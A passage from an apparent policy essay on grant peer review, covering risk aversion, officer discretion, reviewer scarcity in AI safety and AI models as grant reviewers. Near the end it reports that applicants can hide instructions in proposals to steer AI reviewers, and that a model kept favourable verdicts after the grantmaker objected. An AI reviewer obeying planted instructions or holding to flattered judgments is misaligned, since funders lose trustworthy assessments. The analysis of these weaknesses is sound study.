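More novel research, however, had a higher renewal rate, which contradicts the simple claim that panels dislike new ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty for risk was steeper in more novel areas. It was also steeper for new investigators, so established researchers may have more freedom to take risks.

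These comparisons are observational, and all of the grants had already won funding once. Some penalty for risk may also be sensible, since a risky project can fail without teaching anyone much. But when risky grants were renewed, later patents cited their papers more often than papers from safer grants. This is consistent with reviewers having demanded more of risky projects, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a comparison of averages cannot show how the projects that narrowly missed renewal would have done.

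Applicants may also censor themselves before a panel sees anything. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme for COVID-19 research. In it, 78% said they would significantly change their research if funders' demands did not constrain them. Even a panel that judged every submission fairly could receive mostly cautious ones because of its reputation.

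Experiments on reviewers have not settled whether the caution comes from individuals or from the way funders combine their opinions. Wang describes a study in which 605 experienced reviewers judged invented comments on a proposal, and their scores varied more when the comments described more risk. Averaging would hurt risky proposals if funders chose only those with very high scores from everyone. Carson and colleagues (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals with different sets of review scores. The researchers' choices departed systematically from the simple averages that agencies use. Scientists may therefore be willing to make choices that their panels' scoring rules prevent, although the choices in this study were hypothetical and had no consequences for them.

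According to a review of 105 studies, also cited by Wang, bias against innovative work is the best-documented effect of grant review. Given both this review and the contrary result on novelty at NIH, some bias against very unusual proposals is likely, but its size is uncertain and probably varies between funders.

### Energy projects that reviewers would have rejected

If panels undervalue unusual ideas, a funder could let its officers overrule the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied this at ARPA-E, a US agency for high-risk energy technology. Its programme directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms, so they have less reason to build a record of safe choices. Each director designs a programme, collects outside reviews of the proposals and recommends which to fund, and the head of the agency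 nearly always agrees.

The study covers 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with three reviews each on average. Goldstein and Kearney found that 55% of the 165 completed projects would not have been funded if ARPA-E had chosen the same number of proposals in order of average score. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, the director chose nine of 74 proposals from across the whole range of scores.

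Reviewers' scores influenced directors' choices. An extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 points if the agency had strictly followed the ranking. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, while a very low score from another did little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also selected more often than their scores would suggest.

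The low-scoring projects performed about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial progress. However, projects with at least one particularly poor review were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons in their main analysis, so one or two differences like this could be due to chance.

"About as well" is less precise than it sounds. The estimated difference in the chance of producing a publication was 5.5 percentage points in favour of high-scoring projects, but the margin of error runs from roughly 20 points in their favour to nine points against them. The researchers also could not observe the projects that directors rejected despite high scores, which might have done better than either group. (Kearney invests through a firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

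Even a perfect tie would have two possible explanations. The directors may have recognised good projects that the reviewers missed, or the scores may have contained so little information that almost any choice would have done equally well. If the scores were that uninformative, a lottery among feasible proposals could have matched the directors. The study shows that officers can depart from scores on a large scale without an obvious short-term loss, but not that they choose better.

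### Health fellowships

*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020), a study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, reached a less favourable conclusion about officers. Reviewers scored the applicants, but programme staff and institute leaders could fund people out of score order. The reviewers' recommendations predicted good science and a later independent research career better than the staff's discretion did.

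Officers had different jobs in the two programmes. An ARPA-E director chose projects to fit together within a programme the director had designed, and might fund three rival battery designs so that at least one would work. An outside reviewer who read only a few proposals could not have planned that combination. In the fellowship programme, officers mainly had to spot promising scientists, and they had less of an advantage over reviewers at this. The success measures also differed, since an academic career is a natural goal for a fellowship but not for a battery project.

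Officers' discretion to overrule panels therefore seems most useful when they know something reviewers don't, such as how a project fits with the funder's other grants. An officer who merely has different tastes from the panel may choose no better than the panel's scores would. NSF's recent decision to give its officers more freedom may or may not improve its funding choices, depending on how well the officers know the field and how they use that freedom.

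### Funding people for longer

Another approach is to choose good researchers and let them decide what to work on. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US research charity, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. HHMI gave its investigators long-term support, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and were tied to specific projects. The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new subjects more often.

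The researchers adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but HHMI may have noticed promise that those records did not show. The scientists also received money, prestige and freedom together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Azoulay returned to the comparison with Greenblatt and acknowledged that it does not necessarily mean NIH's reviewers punish risk.

The study is an even weaker argument against panels in general, because experts also help choose HHMI's investigators. It mostly tested what happens after selection. A funder could keep its panel and copy the longer grants, although it would commit more money to each person before seeing any results. The AI2050 fellowship copies HHMI's approach only partly, because each award pays for a specific project.

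### Golden tickets and disagreement

The "Golden Ticket" that NSF plans to try has a Danish precedent. Since 2017 the foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme guarantee funding for one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think. According to Wang, the published study of the scheme used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees saw risk, so it does not show whether the chosen projects did better than the alternatives.

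Reviewers would have many chances to use a ticket that lets one of them fund a proposal the panel rejected. In one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the level needed for funding. But in Wang's study of rejected machine learning papers, those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer ranked 7.75 percentile points lower in citations than those chosen by average score.

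Supporters can argue that scarce tickets may make reviewers choose more carefully. They can also argue that Wang's main measure ranks papers by percentile, so a paper that transforms its field scores little higher than one that is merely very successful. That difference matters to a funder that hopes for a few huge successes. Both points are reasons to test tickets on real grants, though neither is evidence that they work.

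Funders could also favour proposals on which reviewers disagree. This is a cruder signal, because a proposal with one strong critic can have the same spread of scores as a proposal with one strong supporter. In Wang's data, choosing the papers with the most disagreement worked better than looking for a lone supporter, but not clearly better than a lottery. One earlier study found that disagreement predicted more citations at the same conference, while another found no relationship among 227 funded biology grants. Disagreement also does not reliably identify new ideas, since reviewers across 49 journals disagreed about equally on more and less novel papers.

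ARPA-E's directors seem to have used disagreement among reviewers more sensibly, as a reason to look at a proposal again. A director could read the supporter's comments and the applicant's reply, then decide whether the critics had missed something. An automatic rule would have funded the proposal without that check.

Funders might instead ask reviewers to score risk and potential benefit separately. A single overall score can hide whether a reviewer thinks a project would achieve little even if it worked, or would achieve a lot but will probably fail. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment to test whether separate scoring can reveal aversion to risk.

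### Unusual ideas in AI safety

None of these studies looked at AI safety grants, and the field differs from medicine in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. Medical reviewers can compare a proposal with decades of established research, while AI safety reviewers have less orthodoxy to defend and often see new ideas, so novelty alone may bother them less. But many have firm views about how AI is likely to go wrong, and a proposal that rejects those views may look mistaken rather than original.

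Funders could start testing for this without waiting for research results, because the medical school's experiment needed only proposals, scores and random assignment. AISI could have sent some of the Alignment Project's expressions of interest to randomly chosen readers, including mathematicians, experimentalists and people outside alignment research, and compared their scores. The comparison would show whether specialists were harsher and whether very unusual proposals scored lower, but not which readers were right.

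Learning how well officers chose projects can take many years. Goldstein and Kearney had at most six years of results and considered that too early to judge ARPA-E's real effect on the energy system. If an AI safety funder waited that long, the models its projects were designed for would no longer be in use. It could check sooner whether a project had changed how developers test or monitor their systems, but an unusual theoretical idea might be valuable long before it had such an effect.

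A golden ticket also increases the risk of funding a harmful project, because one person's misjudgment is enough to get it funded, as it is with independent regrantors. If each of five reviewers independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, while the chance that a majority does is about 0.1%. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so the gap would be smaller.

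A funder can limit this danger by separating doubts about success from warnings about harm. It could let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule colleagues who think Brandt's experiments are too strange or unlikely to work. But if a colleague warned that her results would teach a model to hide its behaviour from monitors, the override would not apply until someone with relevant expertise had examined the warning. ARPA-E's directors could usually disregard a lone critic without much risk, but in AI safety that critic may be the only reviewer who has noticed a danger.

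## Whether there are enough qualified reviewers

A funder that wants experts to check a proposal for dangers has to find them and persuade them to read it. AI safety has few such experts, and conflicts of interest rule out many of them.

### How many people could review a proposal

In September 2025, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work. The estimate was based on a spreadsheet of organisations, an earlier version of which McAleese had used in 2022 to estimate 300 and 100. If the technical side kept growing at the same rate, it reached about 750 by September 2026.

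The true number is probably higher. Readers pointed out organisations that McAleese had missed, and a list of organisations can easily leave out professors who spend a day a week on safety. But the totals also include people in their first job, and there does not seem to be a reliable count of senior researchers. The table shows how much the pool could shrink for a funder that wants experienced, independent reviewers. Only the first row is based on a count, and the other shares are illustrative guesses.

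| Requirement | Assumed share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Works on technical AI safety | | 750 |
| Has enough experience to judge other people's proposals | One in four | About 190 |
| Does not work for an AI company | Two in three | About 125 |
| Is not applying, advising the funder or working closely with an applicant | One in two | About 60 |

The last share may be too generous for a large open call. The Alignment Project received more applications than there are technical researchers in the whole field, by McAleese's count, although many of the applicants came from other subjects. A funder that accepted company researchers as reviewers would have a larger pool.

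### How much reading one call creates

AISI has not published how long its reviewers spent on the Alignment Project, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose each of the 800 expressions of interest had two reviewers, who each spent 15 minutes on it. An applicant could write up to 1,200 words, which takes about five minutes to read. That leaves ten minutes to look at the team's earlier work and judge the proposal on five criteria.

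The total is 800 × 2 × 15 minutes, or 400 hours. Someone who reads for six hours a day reads for 30 hours in a five-day week, so about 13 people could finish in the week AISI allowed. If each reading took half an hour, AISI would need about 27 people.

If three reviewers each spent three hours on every full proposal in the second stage, the 101 proposals would take 909 hours, not counting any panel meeting. Ten people working on nothing else could finish in just over three weeks.

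Sixty independent experts could handle the 303 reviews in this second stage. Each would write about five, which would take 15 hours. However, many would decline. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) says that researchers turn down nine in ten review requests from UKRI, the UK research funder, but cites only a personal communication. If nine in ten of the 60 experts declined, the remaining six would each have about 50 reviews to write, which would take 150 hours. Safety researchers may be more willing to review because they care where the field's money goes, but several funders now run calls and would be asking the same people.

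The experts also have to know the subjects of the proposals they review. The Alignment Project's grants covered so many subjects that perhaps only two or three of the 60 experts could properly check any one proposal.

### Who counts as an expert

A funder short of AI safety specialists can turn to established machine learning academics, who are far more numerous. Although they know the methods, many do not share AI safety researchers' views on what could go wrong, so they may see little point in a well-designed study of a risk they consider remote. Specialists understand the risk but are more likely to have worked with the applicant or to share the applicant's assumptions.

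Replacing one reviewer on a panel can change which project gets funded. Suppose academics would give a careful study of a familiar problem an eight and a rougher study of a neglected danger a five, while specialists would do the reverse. Two academics and one specialist would give the first study an average of seven and the second a six. With two specialists and one academic, the averages swap and the second study gets the money.

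Specialists disagree about which research is useful, so choosing only specialists as reviewers does not solve the problem. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Max Harms, the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, wrote that many applicants wanted to test whether current language models resist correction. He found such tests "both easy and not very interesting". He wanted more philosophy and mathematics, which almost nobody proposed. The fictional researcher Lena Brandt's tests of unmonitored language models would probably not impress him, although they would fit Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda.

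Specialists would also disagree about interpretability. AISI and Schmidt Sciences both welcomed it in some form in their calls, but a panel of three people who shared Buck Shlegeris's low opinion of it might unanimously reject excellent proposals.

A funder could instead ask each group about what it knows best. Machine learning academics would score the methods, and specialists would judge only whether success would reduce a serious risk. If two specialists spent an hour each on that question for every full proposal, the Alignment Project would need about 200 hours of their time instead of 909. The funder would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's assessment, which is partly a judgement about the risk itself.

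### Grantmakers are scarce too

Replacing a panel with a single grantmaker does not avoid the shortage. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety and governance depends on a "tiny number" of advisers. He estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it had planned, and he wrote that each missing hire usually leaves that money in an account for another year. It had also closed a call for proposals, partly because its staff needed the time to create new organisations.

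Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the need, but other evidence supports him. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that several funders told it they worried about finding enough people to manage the money they expect. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, had earlier made a similar admission about those grants. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More grantmakers would therefore not be enough if good proposals were also scarce.

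A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the work requires such rare people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time recommenders, who have sometimes included the commenter, to investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser replied that the fund's recommenders mostly respond to applications, while his staff increasingly design projects and look for founders, which takes longer. He also had private information that made him doubt some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen differently.

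The exchange suggests that part of the shortage comes from the standard each funder sets. Muehlhauser said recent graduates often suit his generalist roles and named four colleagues who had started that way. Another commenter pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving may be overlooking capable people from elsewhere, but it also needs experienced managers to train whoever it hires, and they are harder to find.

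Grantmakers also ask outside experts for advice. According to 80,000 Hours, the experts do not always agree, so the grantmaker needs to know enough to decide whom to believe. An interpretability researcher whom Coefficient Giving consults about a grant may be the same person AISI wants for a panel.

### The rest of science is overloaded as well

Safety funders are looking for reviewers while NIH, the US medical research funder, has a record number of applications to review. On September 8, 2026, NIH announced that it had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding round, with small business applications still to come. The previous record was 33,640. NIH said in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) that most panels would keep discussing only 30% to 35% of applications instead of the usual 50% or so. If that held for all 35,000, panels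 would discuss roughly 5,000 to 7,000 fewer applications than usual.

NIH panels sort the applications they do not discuss into a middle and a bottom group, and NIH can still fund those in the middle. Three reviewers write critiques of every application. NIH has therefore kept individual reviews and cut back on meetings, whereas NSF reduced the number of reviews it requires.

Other funders are under similar pressure. UKRI's competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017, and its award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026). The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 grants to early-career researchers, about 60% more than a year earlier, and plans to fund 373. AI may have made applying easier, but Think Ordo! points out in *Wissenschaft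 im Antragsmodus* (2026) that the council had also widened its eligibility rules. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026), Salmon attributes the competition in the UK partly to AI and partly to tighter budgets, which leave researchers with fewer grants to apply for.

NIH has trouble finding enough reviewers mostly because it receives so many proposals, since it can draw on a very large number of biomedical researchers. AI safety funders receive far fewer proposals, but very few specialists are available to review them. The machine learning academics who could fill in already review conference papers and other funders' proposals.

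### Nearby fields, payment and staff

AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants showed that a funder can recruit many reviewers from nearby fields, but not how well those reviewers choose. AI safety specialists may score proposals differently from reviewers in nearby fields, so a funder that uses both should give each proposal a similar mix of the two.

Payment might persuade more people to review. At £100 an hour, the 909 hours in the earlier example would cost about £91,000, or roughly 0.3% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. No funder appears to have published a trial of whether pay attracts more grant reviewers or improves reviews. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, has studied whether motivational messages make reviewers more willing, but a message is a much weaker incentive than a fee. Payment seems worth trying because it costs so little,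 but it would not add to the number of specialists, and reviewing would still take time from their research.

A funder can also hire researchers, as AISI has done. Staff cannot turn down requests as easily as outsiders, and they learn from one round to the next. Thirteen readers would occupy about an eighth of AISI's technical staff for a week. But a specialist who joins a funder leaves a research team or a panel that needed them, and may later leave the funder too, as Geoffrey Irving did when he moved from AISI to Resolution.

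UKRI, which receives far more applications than AISI, plans to test whether its staff can reject weak ones before outside review. UKRI says it will run the test with the Metascience Unit and share lessons with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. A generalist at UKRI may be able to spot a proposal with no method, but recognising a safety proposal that rests on a mistaken idea of the risk takes more specialised knowledge.

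### Applicants reviewing each other

In distributed peer review, every applicant must also review some of the other applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time, and funders have since tried it.

A UK trial cut decision time by about three months, making the process 53% to 65% faster than typical UKRI calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Of the applicants who answered a survey, 88% said taking part had improved their grant writing. Because so many reviewers were available, the unit could also measure how the consistency of average scores rose with the number of reviewers, from 0.4 with three to 0.7 with nine on a scale from 0 to 1. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost the same increase. Given a reliability of 0.4 for three reviews, it predicts about 0.18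 for a single review and 0.67 for nine.

Few funders could recruit nine outside experts per proposal. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* called this "exceptionally hard" when the trial results came out. Applicants can review each other's proposals instead. If each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applicants had reviewed nine rival proposals, every proposal would have received nine reviews. At three hours per review, each applicant would have spent 27 hours reviewing, which is a lot to ask. Reviewing would be much easier at the first stage, where five 15-minute reviews would take each applicant 75 minutes and give every expression of interest five readers.

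In a German trial, the Volkswagen Foundation used both the method and a panel to assess around 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies. *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* is a summary of the trial by the Research on Research Institute, which helped to run it. Each applicant spent about 60% less time reviewing than a panel member did. But there were so many more reviewers that each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total, so the method spread the work over more people without reducing it.

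Applicants used the scoring criteria as consistently as experienced panellists. Eight in ten of the proposals the applicants would have funded reached the final stage of the panel's review. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the panel did not fund every proposal that got that far. Among applicants who did not get a grant, 60% were still positive about taking part in another such call.

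The main danger of having applicants review each other's proposals is that they compete for the same money and can gain by marking each other down. A funder can remove most of this incentive by splitting applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review only the other's proposals. Another weakness, according to Dementia Researcher, a website for dementia scientists, is that reviewers who work alone cannot question each other or discuss a proposal's finer points.

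If applicants for AI safety funding reviewed each other's proposals, many of the reviewers would be newcomers. They could judge whether a plan was clear and feasible but might not know whether it addressed a real risk. They might also learn from a proposal how to get around a safeguard. A funder could let applicants do the initial screening for clarity and methods, while its own specialists assessed relevance and removed anything hazardous before sharing the proposals.

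British AI researchers are already getting used to distributed peer review. Anyone who applies for time on the UK's public AI computers agrees to review up to five other applications, under the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026. In August, UKRI (2026) issued similar rules for a call on transformative and sustainable AI technologies.

### AI models as reviewers

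*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of AI scoring on recent grant proposals. It compared six language models with the people who had reviewed 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Each model scored each proposal several times, and the study used the average. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, performed best. The table shows how closely its rankings matched those of individual experts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

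| | Gemma with one expert | One expert with another |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model was therefore almost as good as another outside reviewer at predicting what a reviewer would think, mainly because the reviewers agreed so little with each other. It was much worse at predicting the scores of the panel members, who had read the reviews before scoring. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that AI might replace one outside reviewer or help find the weakest proposals, but should not replace the panel.

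The model saw only two sections of each application, and UKRI required the researchers to work offline, which ruled out the largest models. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and might do better. However, matching human scores is a limited goal when nobody knows how well those scores predict good research.

Thorne and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers could spot faults planted in six computer science proposals. They damaged the proposals in 42 ways, for instance by inflating a budget or removing a key team member. The reviewers, all built on a small OpenAI model, caught about 21% of the faults. Reviewing a proposal section by section worked best. A simulated panel, in which the model played characters such as a "Methodological Sceptic", cost much more and did no better than a single reading. The AI reviewers were best at spotting a mismatch between a proposal and the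 funding call, and almost never objected to unclear writing. Thorne and colleagues did not measure how many of the faults human reviewers would catch, so 21% may be better than it sounds.

Harms tried something similar on real AI safety applications, with a stronger model. After making his own notes on 93 applications, he gave each one to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with a description of his methods. The model's verdict matched his in 73% of cases. A program that always answered "not promising" would have matched him at least as often, because he gave that verdict to about 75% of applicants.

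The disagreements were more useful. In 21% of cases, only one of Harms and Claude rated the applicant as promising. Harms reread these applications and usually ended up agreeing with Claude. He may sometimes have been swayed by a fluent argument, and Claude could see a few of his emails to applicants, which hinted at his opinion. Still, the exercise took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and gave some applicants a second chance that a lone grantmaker would not normally have time to offer.

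### Letting AI reject proposals

The risk is greater when an AI system can reject a proposal before anyone reads it. The La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses three algorithms, trained on past applications, to flag biomedical proposals with little chance of funding. Two people then check each flagged proposal. In one round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications, and the human reviewers reinstated 46 that they thought deserved a full assessment. The foundation would have rejected those 46 if it had relied on the algorithms alone.

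The saving was also modest. La Caixa normally asks three experts to review each proposal in detail, so rejecting 76 proposals early saved 228 detailed reviews, about a tenth of the total, but required 244 quick checks. Algorithms trained on past winners may also give low scores to ideas unlike those the funder has supported before. AI safety funders have few past winners to train them on, and even fewer whose value is clear.

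CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call in the UK, went further and used AI to reject half of the applications before any human saw them, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September. After a backlash, CRANE promised to look at every application again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026), so it lost much of the time it had hoped to save.

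UKRI itself is moving more cautiously. As part of a plan to halve its processing times by 2031, it will run AI on past applications and compare the results with its actual decisions. It has promised to keep human judgement central. NSF already uses simpler automation. In a December 2025 memo, it told programme officers to make as much use as possible of tools that find proposals they should return without review. Schmidt Sciences' policy goes further and allows AI to help evaluate proposals.

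Confidentiality limits how funders can use AI to review proposals. In 2023 NIH banned reviewers from uploading applications to online AI tools, because it could not guarantee that the ideas would stay private. Some American agencies are now relaxing such restrictions, and Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* describes a pilot at ARPA-H, a US health research agency. A funder can keep proposals private by running a model on its own computers, but may then have to settle for a weaker one, as Thelwall and colleagues did. AI safety funders have an extra reason for care, because sending proposals to a commercial model may give an AI company early notice of research meant to expose flaws in its products.

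### AI-written proposals and manipulation

Applicants already use AI heavily. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public awards from NSF and NIH between 2021 and 2025. An earlier version of the study, *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), found that AI use rose sharply from 2023 and that proposals with more AI involvement were more like work the same agency had recently funded. Those proposals were also more likely to succeed at NIH, but not at NSF. The study cannot show that AI caused either pattern, since people who write conventional proposals may use AI more. But if AI does make proposals more alike, reviewers will have more to read and will find it harder to choose between proposals.

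Harms noticed in his own round that many applications resembled each other, and he was most excited by those that did not. He counts obvious AI writing against an applicant because it may mean the applicant has little motivation or cannot tell good work from bad. He admits that this rule hurts brilliant outsiders who do not know how to write a compelling application, some of whom may also not be fluent in English, and he has not found a solution.

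Applicants can also tailor a proposal to an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in the document, or by running a public model on the funder's criteria and revising until the proposal scores well. AI tools for vetting science are reportedly easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Harms found no hidden instructions in his applications. But in two cases Claude gave favourable verdicts to applicants who cited his work in ways he thought were superficial, and it kept those verdicts after he objected. Publishing detailed criteria helps honest newcomers but also makes this kind of imitation easier.

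Talking to applicants is a partial defence. Harms held video calls with the finalists he was least sure about, and UKRI plans interviews for some higher-risk awards. A half-hour call with each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applicants would take one interviewer about 50 hours, a small addition to 909 hours of reviewing. The calls would work only if the interviewer knew enough about AI safety to ask a question the applicant had not prepared for.
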